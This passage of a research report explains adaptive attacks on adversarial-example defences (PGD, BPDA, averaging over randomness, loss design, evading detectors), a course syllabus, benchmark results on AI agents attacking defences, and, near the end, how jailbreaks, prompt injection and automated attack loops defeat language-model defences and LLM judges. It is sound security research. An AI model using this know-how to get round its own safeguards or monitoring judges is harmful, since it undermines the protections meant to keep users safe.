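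Reversing the detector, so that it rejects whatever looks least suspicious, wouldn't stop an attacker who knew about the change. The attacker could aim for scores in the middle of the ordinary range, where the detector can't separate the two kinds of photograph in either direction. The very low AUC also shows that the attack beat the detector by a wide margin, so a small repair to the defence would probably not save it. If the AUC had been 0.40, the defence's designers might still have hoped that a small repair would be enough.

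The failed attempts after the second hour are perhaps the most instructive part for a beginner, because published papers seldom include them. Carlini concludes that people greatly overestimate how hard it is to break defences. He calls it "often a purely mechanical process" and says that standard techniques were more than sufficient here. But he had been breaking defences for years, and the process may not be mechanical for a student who doesn't yet know which standard technique to try. He also recorded only one session with one defence, and the code he received covered only the CIFAR photographs. His written account of the attack has the more cautious title *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*.

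### Seminars, notebooks and supervisors

University courses tend to involve more reading and less attacking. In Dartmouth's seminar *COSC 189.40 Topics in Adversarial Machine Learning*, students lead weekly discussions of recent papers from the leading security and machine-learning conferences. The seminar covers altered inputs, poisoned training data, stolen models, privacy leaks and the defences against them. Students in such a course learn to compare threat models across many kinds of attack, which they couldn't do in a course on image classifiers alone.

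Lectures can give students a vocabulary for failures they will meet later. In *Lecture 7 Defenses against Evasion Attacks*, for a University of Idaho course, Vakanski (2024) groups defences into detectors, gradient masking and robust optimisation, which includes adversarial training. He subdivides gradient masking by what goes wrong with the gradients, which may vanish, explode, break up or vary at random. A student who knows this classification has some idea where to look when PGD fails. However, the outline lists gradient masking and adversarial training side by side as kinds of defence, and anyone who has broken a masked defence will know that adversarial training has held up much better.

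Beginners also need to write an attack themselves at some point. In *Part 3* of an online *Adversarial AI Course*, students work through an interactive notebook for 30 to 60 minutes, then spend one and a half to two hours on an assignment generating adversarial examples and exploring some defences. The whole module takes about as long as Carlini needed for one defence, and Schneier would have had the student spend a week on a single cipher before looking at the answer. An assignment of this length can teach someone to run an attack, but it leaves little time to get stuck and have to work out why an attack isn't working.

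*Evasion Attacks* (2026) is a small research project that compares attacks on an image classifier and a text classifier. Its scope is deliberately narrow so that the work is reproducible and within a student's reach. It uses two attacks on images rather than one, and it describes simple defences that clean up the input as only partial mitigations. Making modest claims like this is a good habit to learn on a first project.

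People who want to study alone can start with Carlini's (2018) reading list, which alternates between papers on attacks and papers on defences. It helps newcomers choose among the papers on adversarial examples, of which there were more than 1,000 by his count at the time. He last updated the list in November 2019, so readers will also need newer material.

None of these formats has anyone read the student's attack code, which a supervisor who has broken defences can do. Even when the result looks good, an experienced reader can notice that the attack aims at the wrong goal, as happened to the group with one detector per class, or that it stopped after ten steps. The student can also watch the supervisor work, and Carlini's recording is a fair substitute for people who have no such supervisor. But supervision reaches few people, and a supervisor who helped invent the defence has the same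 interest as the student in a high robustness score.

### A twelve-week syllabus

These materials would fit into one university term. The plan below follows Schneier in having students attempt each break before they see the answer, but it shortens his ten days per target to about a week.

| Weeks | Target | Task | What the student hands in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | An image classifier with no defence | Write a one-step attack and PGD from scratch | Code, and accuracy under each attack |
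| 3 | The honeypot defence | Watch Carlini until 43:38, attack alone for the rest of the week, then watch the remainder | A log of every attempt, including the failures, with its AUC |
| 4–8 | Four of the rewritten defences and one adversarially trained network, in an order the student doesn't know | Attack each for a week before reading any published attack on it | Altered images, which the instructor runs through a clean copy of the defence |
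| 9–10 | A published defence in its authors' own code | Reproduce the reported accuracy, attack the defence, then read the published re-test | All three accuracy figures, and an explanation of the differences |
| 11–12 | A defence of the student's own | Attack it, write down a robustness claim, then exchange defences with a classmate | The claim, and the accuracy left after the classmate's attack |

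The course includes an adversarially trained network because students who attack only broken defences learn to expect every defence to break. They get no practice in deciding when to stop, and might keep attacking until an error in their own code makes the accuracy appear to fall to zero. If one target in five keeps much of its accuracy, students need evidence to conclude either that a defence is broken or that it withstands attack.

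In weeks 9 and 10, the instructor should choose a defence whose code is known to run. The last exercise introduces a conflict of interest, because until then students attack only other people's work. Students should write down the claim before the exchange so that nobody can adjust it afterwards.

### How AI agents did on the same exercises

Carlini and Kurakin's exercises have also been used to test AI agents, meaning language models that can run code, read the output and decide what to try next. The benchmark has 75 implementations, of which 24 are the exercises and 51 come from the original research code of the 46 papers. For each, the agent gets the defence's code, a working version that classifies images, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it can change them. It must return 1,000 altered images within that limit. Carlini and colleagues count a defence as broken if its accuracy under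 attack falls below half its ordinary accuracy.

The standard for counting an exercise as broken is fairly lenient, so an agent can pass without finding the best attack. One exercise counted as broken when accuracy fell from 85.8% to 42.0%. In one pair, accuracy stayed at about 34 or 35% for several agents, which might be genuine robustness.

Models that were given the code and asked for an attack broke nothing, even with eight attempts. When they could run and correct their code up to 30 times, they had only two or three successes. The researchers then divided the work into four steps, modelled on what a human attacker does. The agent first makes the defence run correctly on an image, then makes gradients pass through it, then tries a single step along the gradient, and finally repeats that step many times. With these steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises. It broke 6 of the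 51 defences in original code, although one caption in the preprint gives 9.

The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that several agents together broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the defences in their original code. Newer models have since replaced the ones named in the paper.

Messy code explains part of the gap. The preprint breaks down the results of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on original code. Of 51 defences, it got 31 to run properly and passed gradients through 22. A single-step attack worked on 13, and the full attack broke 11. So 29 of its 40 failures came before it passed gradients through the defence, though Carlini and colleagues caution that success at the intermediate steps is partly a matter of judgement. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a programming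 library, because they kept calling functions that version doesn't have. Leaving those 16 out raises Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate on original code from about 22% to 31%, still well below its 54% on the exercises.

Some of the gap comes from differences between the defences in the two sets rather than from the code. The larger set includes adversarial training and several of its variants. One of these, TRADES, still had 57.2% accuracy after the best agent's attack, down from 85.4%. If a network keeps more than half its accuracy under even the strongest possible attack, it can never count as broken, so a perfect score on the original code may be impossible. Isolating the effect of the code would require testing the same defences in both their original and their rewritten form.

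Models' scores on the exercises were also poor predictors of their scores on original code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the exercises and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 79%, but Carlini and colleagues found that they broke 13% and 30% of the defences in original code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than Sonnet 3.5 on the exercises but better on the original code.

The purification method based on self-supervision, one of the defences in the larger set, shows how much measured robustness depends on the tester. Croce and colleagues had found a robust accuracy of 3.7% for it. Under the agents' attacks, its accuracy was 6.4% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 9.0% with GPT-4o, 63.8% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 85.5% with o1. The last figure alone would make the defence look excellent. The honeypot defence is also in the set, and none of the agents in the preprint lowered its accuracy, although Carlini had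 published his attack on it five years earlier.

The results only loosely support the syllabus's two weeks on original code for human students. Agents and people get stuck in different places. A person who calls a function that doesn't exist will usually look up the right one, while the agents repeated the error for most of a session. A model may also have read published attacks on these defences during its training, though Carlini and colleagues doubt that this helped much, because even giving the model the attack paper made no significant difference. Most importantly, the agents took the exercises as a test and learned nothing from them. Their scores give some indication of how hard the exercises are compared with real research code, but don't show whether a person who works through them gets better at attacking real defences.

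### Whether practice leads to fewer false claims

Schneier writes that the only way to become a good designer of ciphers is to break them, "Lots of them. Again and again", and that a designer's belief in a new cipher is worth something only if that designer has broken others. This is an experienced cryptographer's opinion, and he gives no figures for his students. Carlini's recording has no figures either, and the benchmark tested only programs. None of these works links training to fewer false robustness claims.

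Even if people who had taken such a course did well, it would be hard to tell whether the course was the reason. Schneier tells students who can't break any of the ciphers to find another line of work, so his course selects people as well as training them. Those who finish it may have been unusually persistent or suspicious from the start. Similarly, researchers who break defences have been observed to make careful claims about their own, but they may already have been careful before they began breaking them.

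A controlled study would have to assign training at random. Researchers with similar preparation could either work through the exercises or spend the same number of hours reading about attacks. The reading group is needed because any extra time spent on the subject might help. Everyone would then build a defence and state its robust accuracy. An independent team, unaware of who had done the exercises, would attack all the defences and measure how far each claimed accuracy exceeded the accuracy under the team's strongest attack.

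Such a study could be small if training had a large effect. Suppose that 70% of the readers overstated their defences and practice cut this to 35%. About 30 people in each group would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If practice only reduced the share to 60%, the study would need about 350 people in each group. That many would be hard to recruit in a specialised field, and attacking all their defences would take a lot of work.

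Capture-the-flag scores would be much easier to collect, but they measure whether somebody can find a known weakness. A researcher with a new defence doesn't know whether it has one and would usually prefer to find nothing. Someone could therefore score well on every exercise and still stop too early when testing their own defence. The exchange of defences in weeks 11 and 12 is closer to the real situation. An instructor who kept students' claims about their defences and their classmates' test results over several years could see whether the overstatements shrank as the course improved, and could later re-test the defences that former students publish.

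## Designing an attack for one particular defence

Carlini and colleagues tell anyone who has finished a defence to ask "what attack could possibly defeat this defense?" Tramèr and colleagues wrote up their thirteen attacks to show how they answered that question, including their wrong guesses. An attack on a classifier proceeds roughly in this order. The attacker reads the paper and the code, writes down how the defence could fail, and reproduces its reported numbers. The attacker then makes sure that the whole defence runs correctly on an ordinary image, obtains useful gradients, chooses a loss that is high exactly when the attack succeeds, and only then optimises. The attacker often has to return to an earlier step after running into trouble at a later one.

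### Reading the defence and running it

An attack has to defeat the defence as implemented, which may differ from the paper's description. The main text of the paper on mixup inference describes an adaptive attack that averages several finished adversarial examples, while the appendix describes a single attack that averages gradients as it runs. Tramèr and colleagues found from the code that the paper's evaluation had used the first method. This is the weaker method, because averaging several failed adversarial examples is unlikely to produce a successful one.

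The attacker next guesses where the defence is weak. One of the thirteen defences, a generative classifier, tries to reconstruct the image once for each class and adds up four terms to score how well that class fits. A detector then rejects images whose scores look unusual. Tramèr and colleagues guessed that one of the four terms would matter far more than the others, and that images that fooled the classifier would need only slight changes to get past the detector. They compared the terms, found that only one varied much between classes, and attacked that one. Accuracy fell below 5% on both handwritten digits and photographs, and the detector caught only 20% of the altered digits and 10% of the altered photographs. Writing a guess down makes a failed attack more informative, because the attacker knows which idea it tested.

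Before changing anything, the attacker repeats the original experiment, as Carlini did with the honeypot defence. Tramèr and colleagues did the same for ME-Net, a defence that deletes pixels at random and reconstructs them. They reran the attack from the ME-Net paper and measured 35% accuracy for the ordinary version and 50% for the adversarially trained one, in line with the published results.

The forward pass is the computation that turns an image into an answer. It has to include every component of the real system, but two groups in the 2022 batch attacked only the network underneath their defence. Random defences need extra care because their answers to the same image can vary. When Tramèr and colleagues gave the generative classifier the same unaltered digit several times in a row, it made a mistake 5 to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit an image until the classifier got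 it wrong. To rule out such lucky successes, Athalye and colleagues also scored their attack on random resizing by a stricter rule, counting an image only if the defence misclassified it ten times out of ten.

### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks on classifiers are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which an earlier section described in words. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give its update rule, which in this report's notation is

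$$
x_{t+1}=\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{x_t}L(f(x_t),y)\big)\Big)
$$

Here *x* is the original photograph, *x*ₜ the altered one after *t* steps, *y* the correct label and *f* the network. The attacker wants to raise the loss *L*. The gradient ∇*L* has one number for each colour value, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each number (+1, −1 or 0), and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any colour value that has gone past the limit ε back to the limit.

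If the limit is 8, the step size is 2 and the gradient stays positive, the attack moves a colour value of 120 to 122, 124, 126 and 128, and then keeps it there. Taking the sign of the gradient makes sense because the limit applies to each colour value separately. A full step on every value gives the largest increase in loss that the gradient predicts, even if some of its entries are very small.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on each of five images from 100,000 random starting points within the perturbation limit and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. They based this conjecture on normally and adversarially trained networks whose gradients were informative, but many defences make gradients uninformative.

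### A smooth stand-in for a step without a gradient

To compute a gradient, a program works backwards through the components of the defence and multiplies their slopes together, a process called the backward pass. If one component has a slope of zero, the whole product is zero.

For example, suppose a classifier has two inputs, *a* and *b*, and answers correctly whenever the score 2*a* − *b* − 0.5 is positive. The defence rounds each input to the nearest 0.1 before computing the score. The attacker starts at (0.50, 0.40), where the score is 1.00 − 0.40 − 0.50 = 0.10, and may change each input by at most 0.1.

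The rounding function is flat almost everywhere. If *a* moves from 0.50 to 0.51, the rounded value is still 0.5, so the slope is zero. The gradient of the whole defence is (0, 0), so PGD never leaves the starting point. Someone who looked only at this result would conclude that the defence resists PGD.

Now suppose the attacker keeps the rounding when computing the score, but computes the gradient as if rounding were the identity, a function that returns its input unchanged. The gradient becomes (2, −1), so the attacker lowers *a* and raises *b*. One full step leads to (0.40, 0.50), which rounding does not change, and the score is 0.80 − 0.50 − 0.50 = −0.20. The classifier now gives the wrong answer, although neither input has moved by more than 0.1.

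Athalye and colleagues call this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. For a defence *f*(*g*(*x*)), in which *g* is the awkward step and *h* a smooth function resembling it, the approximation is

$$
\nabla_x f(g(x))\;\approx\;J_h(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=g(x)}
$$

*J*ₕ is the matrix of partial derivatives of the stand-in *h*. The network's gradient is still evaluated at *u* = *g*(*x*), the real output of *g*. If *h* is the identity, *J*ₕ drops out.

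The attacker should use the stand-in only on the backward pass. If the attacker in the example ignored the rounding and moved by 0.01 at a time, the unrounded score would be −0.02 after four steps, at (0.46, 0.44), and the attack would appear to have worked. But the defence rounds this point back to (0.5, 0.4) and still gives the correct answer. If the attacker keeps the rounding on the forward pass, the score stays at 0.10 for four steps, so the attack seems to be failing. By the sixth step, the score has fallen to −0.20 because both inputs have crossed a rounding boundary. Athalye and colleagues found the same problem with real defences. Using the stand-in on both passes was useless against PixelDefend and many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

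The identity function suits steps whose output looks like their input, such as JPEG compression or a reduction in the number of colour levels. It doesn't suit thermometer encoding, which with ten levels turns the value 0.66 into 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues instead replaced each sudden jump from zero to one with a gradual ramp. For a network with the encoding but no adversarial training, this reduced accuracy to zero, compared with 50% under the defence authors' own attack within the same limit.

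Sometimes a step in a defence only appears to have no gradient. One defence compresses each image with a frequency transform and then restores it. Tramèr and colleagues found that every part of this process was already differentiable and only needed rewriting in a library that computes gradients automatically. A standard attack then had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes the opposite situation, in which networks strongly mask their gradients although every component is differentiable.

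When real gradients exist but may be poor, an attacker can try both those and gradients from a differentiable stand-in. *Keep It Real* (2025) compares the two on defences that compress and restore a photograph before classifying it. Against a compression method with realistic output, real gradients gave the best or nearly the best attack, but with changes of up to 16/255, a neural network stand-in sometimes did better. Tramèr and colleagues warn that BPDA works only on steps that are already almost differentiable, and that attackers shouldn't use it to force a gradient through arbitrary functions.

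### Averaging over a defence's randomness

A defence that makes random choices gives a different gradient each time. The attacker wants an image that works for most of these choices, so the useful quantity is the gradient of the average loss:

$$
\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x),y)\big]\;\approx\;\frac{\nabla_x L(f_{r_1}(x),y)+\dots+\nabla_x L(f_{r_n}(x),y)}{n}
$$

Here *r* stands for the random choices, and *r*₁ to *r*ₙ are *n* independent draws of them. The attacker runs the defence *n* times on the same image, averages the *n* gradients, takes one step, and makes new draws for the next. With 40 draws, the random error in the gradient is about a sixth of what it is with one.

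The method is called expectation over transformation (EOT). *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced it for a different purpose, which was to make altered images that still fool a classifier when the camera angle changes. Athalye and colleagues then turned it against random defences. One of these switches off some of the signals in each layer at random, and its authors had tested it with a single gradient step. Averaging ten draws per step brought its accuracy to 9% within about half the usual limit and to zero within the full limit. (They also had to repair a division by numbers close to zero, which made the gradients explode.)

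An attack on a randomised defence needs to use fresh random draws. The group that resized and padded photographs at random had tried an attack that targeted a small, fixed set of paddings. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack was overfitted to that set and did not work on other paddings.

Tramèr and colleagues needed both remedies for ME-Net. The original evaluation had used the identity as a stand-in and restarted the attack many times, but each step relied on a single random choice of deleted pixels. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 40 such choices, accuracy fell to 15% for the ordinary version and to 32% for the adversarially trained one. They then found that the reason for using the identity was partly wrong, because the reconstruction was supposed to restore the photograph but its output looked much like the version with pixels missing. They tried a more accurate attack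 that used the stand-in only for the reconstruction, but it did slightly worse.

If an attack still fails, researchers can switch off the defence's randomness to see whether it was the cause. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) applies this check to a defence whose plotted loss surface around a photograph was full of spikes. Fixing the random choices made the surface much smoother but left a local minimum that could trap an attack, so averaging over those choices would not have been enough on its own.

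Averaging also can't correct an error that always points the same way. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defence that distorts the scores a querying attacker sees. The paper argues that the defence withstands EOT because the distortion is consistent rather than random, but concedes that its results don't prove this explanation. If the explanation is right, an attacker who knows the defence should try to work out the distortion and undo it. Averaging isn't always necessary, either. *A Curious Case* reports that ordinary PGD was very effective against sets of networks that answered at random, because the networks shared an architecture and one altered image worked on all of them.

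### Choosing the loss and optimising it

PGD raises whatever loss the attacker gives it, so the loss has to rise as the attack gets closer to success. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. A common alternative is the margin:

$$
L(x',y)=\max_{i\ne y} z_i(x')-z_y(x')
$$

where *z*ᵢ is the score for class *i*. The margin is positive exactly when some wrong class has a higher score than the correct one.

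An attack can work much better with one loss than with another. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence whose highest score tended to be near 0 while the other nine were near −200. The probability of the correct class then differs from 1 by about 10⁻⁸⁶, which ordinary computer arithmetic treats as zero, so the cross-entropy gives PGD no gradient to follow. Dividing the scores by a constant, which had worked on an older defence, only reduced accuracy from 24% to 18%. The defence turns a photograph into a list of numbers and picks the class whose fixed target list is nearest. Tramèr and colleagues therefore minimised the distance to a wrong class's target instead, and accuracy dropped below 0.5%.

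An attack that uses an unsuitable loss can fail even against an undefended network. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied attacks on classifiers for paper ballots. One network kept 16% accuracy under a cross-entropy attack that could change every pixel to any value. Switching to another well-known attack made little difference, because all the iterative attacks that used this loss had the same problem.

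The size of the gradient also matters if the attack doesn't take its sign. In the reported tests of one detector, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and more than 32% with the margin loss. The gap between the two is usually a few points, so Tramèr and colleagues looked at the code and found that its version of PGD left out the sign. When a network is confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy can be 100,000 times smaller than when the network is undecided, and without the sign the steps shrink in proportion.

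A loss can also be easy to raise but a poor measure of the attack's success. For the defence with one detector per class, the original evaluation of one version used an attack that tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. An attack can do that by raising all the scores equally, which leaves the classifier's answer unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. A consistent loss is often easier to find when the attack aims at a particular wrong class, as theirs did here.

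Spending more computing time becomes worthwhile only at this stage. With the error-correcting code, replacing an unstable calculation and switching to a margin-type loss cut accuracy from the reported 57% to below 20%. Accuracy fell below 5% when the attack targeted each of the nine wrong classes, with five random starts for each, and counted a success at any step.

The step size and the number of steps have to fit together. The group that trained several networks to disagree used ten steps, each a tenth of the limit. These steps can move a colour value by at most one limit in total, but the allowed range is two limits wide, so if PGD starts near one edge, it can't reach the other. This may be why a similar attack that always started from the original photograph did better than PGD in that group's results, an oddity that Tramèr and colleagues had noticed.

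### k-winners-take-all from hypothesis to result

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) introduced a defence, k-WTA, designed to leave PGD without usable gradients. It changes one component of an ordinary network. After each layer, most networks set negative signals to zero and pass on the rest. A k-WTA network passes on only the *k* largest signals in the layer and sets all others to zero. In the version with the best results, a layer with 1,000 signals keeps 100.

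A tiny change to the photograph can push the signal in 100th place below the one in 101st. The next layer then receives a different pattern, and the network's output jumps. Xiao and colleagues proved that in a sufficiently wide layer even small changes to the input almost always alter the pattern. They said they wanted adversarial examples to be "evasive rather than eliminated". That aim is hard to reconcile with a claim of robust accuracy, because wrong answers count against robust accuracy even when they are hidden.

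Xiao and colleagues also knew of no smooth approximation of k-WTA that an attacker could use in its place, and they argued that the errors of any approximation would accumulate from layer to layer. To test for gradient masking, they used transfer attacks, which alter photographs to fool one network and then try them on another. These did less damage than PGD, which they took as a sign that gradient-based attacks were the stronger threat.

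Tramèr and colleagues doubted that inference. Transfer attacks depend on how similar the two networks are, and even the best typically succeed less than half the time, so they can seldom refute a claim of 50% accuracy or less. An attack that queries the k-WTA network itself might do much better. The researchers also noted that the original attacks had each run only once, for 20 to 40 steps.

They first ran PGD with 400 steps. The loss fluctuated sharply, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the network's scores along a random direction from an unaltered photograph. Even with changes of at most 0.1%, where the threat model allows about 3%, the curve consisted of flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, so the gradient at any point described only the stretch containing that point. Xiao and colleagues had plotted a similarly jagged surface and presented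 it as the reason their defence worked.

Based on the plot, Tramèr and colleagues measured the slope over a wider area. At each step of the final attack, they averaged it over 20,000 random points around the current photograph, which typically differed from it by the full limit of 8/255 in each colour value. A hundred steps required about two million evaluations of the network for one photograph. In the table of results, the first two columns of figures come from Xiao and colleagues, and the last from Tramèr and colleagues.

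| Training | Ordinary network, original attacks | k-WTA, original attacks | k-WTA, final attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.0% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 43.6% | 50.7% (50.0% as Tramèr and colleagues quote it) | 0.16% |

As with thermometer encoding, the attack used in adversarial training was too weak to prepare the network for a stronger one.

It is unclear whether the attack compares scores or averages gradients. Tramèr and colleagues describe a query attack that compares scores at different points, but the formula they print averages the network's own gradients at those points. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a later study of query-based attacks, treats theirs as a white-box attack and says that they never tested the query version. The two methods can give different results. In the rounding example, the gradient is zero at nearly every point, so averaging gradients gives zero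 however many points the attacker samples. Comparing scores does work there. With *b* at 0.40, the score is −0.10 at *a* = 0.40 and 0.30 at *a* = 0.60, which gives the correct slope of 2. The stretches of a k-WTA network are not perfectly flat, however, so averaging its gradients can still give the attacker a useful direction.

The same difficulty arises in newer systems. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026) presents a way to defend models that read both images and text against images altered to take control of them. The defence uses gradients to find the most suspicious pieces of an image and masks the top *k*. Without it, the attack succeeded 82.73% of the time at one of the limits tested. When the authors included the masking in every step of the attack, it succeeded 19.09% of the time, and they found the optimisation unstable. Given the k-WTA result, this instability is a reason to treat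 19% as a minimum for the attack's possible success rate and to try averaging the gradient over a wider area.

### Fooling a classifier and its detector together

A detector gives the attacker a second aim besides fooling the classifier. The obvious loss adds the two aims together with a weight:

$$
L(x')=L_{\text{classifier}}(x')+\lambda\,L_{\text{detector}}(x')
$$

If λ is too small, the detector rejects the image, and if it is too large, the classifier still gets the image right. A suitable value may differ from one photograph to the next. Carlini avoided the problem in his attack on the honeypot defence by working on one aim at a time, and Tramèr and colleagues did the same with the defence that has a detector for each class. For a chosen wrong class *t*, they used

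$$
L(x',t)=\begin{cases} z_t(x')-\max_{i\ne t}z_i(x') & \text{if this difference is below }\kappa\\[2pt] h_t(x') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

where *h*ₜ is the score that the detector for class *t* gives the image. The attack first makes *t* the classifier's answer by a small margin κ. From then on it raises only *h*ₜ, and it returns to the classifier if the margin shrinks. It never spends any of the permitted change on the other detectors, or on making the classifier more confident than it needs to be.

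Another approach is to imitate an ordinary image so closely that a detector cannot distinguish the two. One of the thirteen defences adds random noise to a photograph and rejects it if the class scores shift too much. This detects PGD's images because the network is abnormally confident about them. It also detects images from attacks that seek the smallest possible change, because these lie so close to the boundary between two classes that noise often changes the answer. Tramèr and colleagues therefore picked an unaltered photograph of another class and altered the original image until its class scores matched those of that photograph.

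The defence's authors had claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks. The matching attack always fooled the classifier, and the defence detected 17% of the altered photographs with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged over the noise, the defence detected none of them, although it rejects some ordinary photographs by mistake. The defence's authors had already tried averaging, but they used the standard loss, which still produced images that made the classifier overconfident.

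A third detector applies two tests. The first rejects an image if noise changes the network's answer too much, which catches images close to a decision boundary. The second rejects an image if PGD needs too many steps to change the answer, which catches images far from a boundary. The researchers who proposed the detector attacked it with a four-term loss, and two of the terms needed BPDA. Tramèr and colleagues used ordinary PGD to make an image that the network confidently misclassified, drew a straight line from it to the original photograph, and searched the line for a point that passed both tests. On CIFAR-10, this attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero, and the detector rejected none of the adversarial images.

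### Why simple attacks often win, and why no recipe covers every defence

The search along a line has one number to adjust, so if it fails, the attacker can check every point on the line and see which test rejected it. If a loss with four terms fails, the cause may be any of the terms, their weights, or the approximated gradients. One term may also be so large that the others have no effect, as Tramèr and colleagues suspected here. They report that their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers, and that they added a component only after something simpler had failed.

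Simple attacks can still take a lot of computation, as the two million evaluations for k-WTA show. They may also look more obvious in print than they were, since it takes experience to know which parts of a defence to ignore. And simplicity does not explain every success. One defence transcribes part of a recording and compares the result with the matching part of the full transcript. Its authors had designed almost the same attack that Tramèr and colleagues later used, but theirs often failed even with no limit on how much it could change the sound. Tramèr and colleagues made it succeed every time, with changes only slightly larger than those needed against an undefended system. They suspected a fault in the original attack code but could not confirm it, because the defence's authors had not released that code.

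The rule about consistent losses also has exceptions. Another defence takes a majority vote among three networks. Tramèr and colleagues first attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities, although they knew it wouldn't always agree with the vote. This reduced accuracy to 1.5%, so they didn't look for a better loss.

They therefore ask other researchers not to copy their attacks as templates, citing an informal theorem that for any attack, somebody can build a weak defence that stops it. Suppose the defence in the rounding example rounds *a* and *b*, replaces each with one minus its value, and adjusts the formula so that every score stays the same. It is exactly as easy to fool as before. But an attacker who again treats the first step as the identity gets a gradient with the wrong sign, moves to (0.60, 0.30), and raises the score from 0.10 to 0.40. An attacker who has read the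 code uses one minus the input as the stand-in and succeeds at once.

Standard tools have the same limit. Tramèr and colleagues compared their results with AutoAttack's on four defences that both had tested, and in two cases AutoAttack only partly succeeded where their own attacks broke the defence completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to many of the other defences, such as detectors. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated. At that time automation meant a fixed program, and the informal theorem doesn't apply in the same way to an AI agent that reads a defence's code and writes a new attack for it. Carlini and colleagues, whose benchmark tests such agents, argue that an agent able to solve the benchmark would be producing research-quality results.

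## Testing defences of language models

Attacks on image classifiers depend on the attacker being able to change a pixel by a tiny amount and to tell clearly when the attack has succeeded, which is when the classifier picks a wrong class. A language model, however, reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words and can't be changed by tiny amounts. It also answers in free text, and people may disagree about whether an answer is harmful.

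Researchers mostly study two kinds of attack on language models. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to produce something its developer forbids, such as instructions for a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone else targets the user by hiding instructions in an email or web page. The model reads it on the user's behalf and follows the instructions. Prompt injection is most dangerous when the model is an agent with tools, which are functions that let it send messages, change files or move money.

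### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

In their position paper *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2025) argue that the move to language models has made an unsolved problem worse.

Even defining the problem is difficult. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and text has no equivalent of the limit of 8 steps per colour value used for images, so an attacker may write anything. Some threat models even let the attacker retrain the model. If any forbidden output counts as success, an attacker can succeed trivially by pasting a dangerous text into the conversation and asking the model to repeat it, which reveals nothing about the model's weaknesses.

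Searching for attacks is harder too. PGD works on photographs because many small changes add up. With text, the attacker can use the gradient only to pick candidate token swaps, and a single swap may change the model's behaviour unpredictably. The attacker also needs a measure of success to optimise. Attackers often use the probability that the model's reply starts by agreeing to help, although such a reply may still contain nothing useful. Rando and colleagues report that people working by hand still found worse failures than automated methods did, often through role-play or persuasion spread over several messages.

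Because people can't read every answer, researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Rando and colleagues list several ways such a judge can err. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. An attack strong enough to confuse the model under test may also confuse the judge. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, the two will tend to miss the same cases. A defence that blocks every answer the judge would count as a successful attack automatically gets a perfect score.

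One opposing view they discuss is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images, because a model must never explain how to build a bomb, whereas a classifier has to say "dog" for some photographs and not for others. They answer that an attacker can split a forbidden request into questions that each look innocent. Their complaint about definitions applies less to prompt injection. Whether an agent emailed a stranger is a matter of fact that a test program can check without a judge.

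### Four kinds of attack with a common loop

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the largest re-evaluation of language-model defences so far. The team, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities and smaller organisations, presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They found that most researchers proposing recent defences had tested them either on a fixed list of known attack texts or with a general-purpose attack program on a small budget. They consider this worse than the testing of image-classification defences ten years earlier.

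Researchers attacked twelve defences with four kinds of methods. Each method repeatedly proposes candidate texts, scores them against the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates whatever produces the next candidates.

- The gradient attack proposes token swaps that the model's gradients suggest, and scores them by the model's loss. It is expensive. The best-known version, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps to optimise 20 tokens, or 256,000 queries in all. Nasr and colleagues call such attacks unreliable and used theirs on only one defence.
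- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a second language model writes the candidates. It sees the target's response and a score, and tries again, five times per session and in 32 sessions per test case. Training then adjusts its weights to favour what scored well.
- The search attack also uses a language model to write candidates, but leaves its weights alone. A program keeps a varied pool of earlier attempts, shows some of them to the model with their results, and asks for better ones. A further model grades each attempt from 1 to 10, because a bare "failed" would not tell the search which failures came close. The limit was 800 queries per case.
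- People followed the same steps by hand, in a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

All the attacks used known methods, and the work was in adapting them to each defence, as it was with the thirteen image defences of 2020. For the reinforcement-learning attack, this included giving the attacking model the methodology section of the defence's paper.

### What happened to the twelve defences

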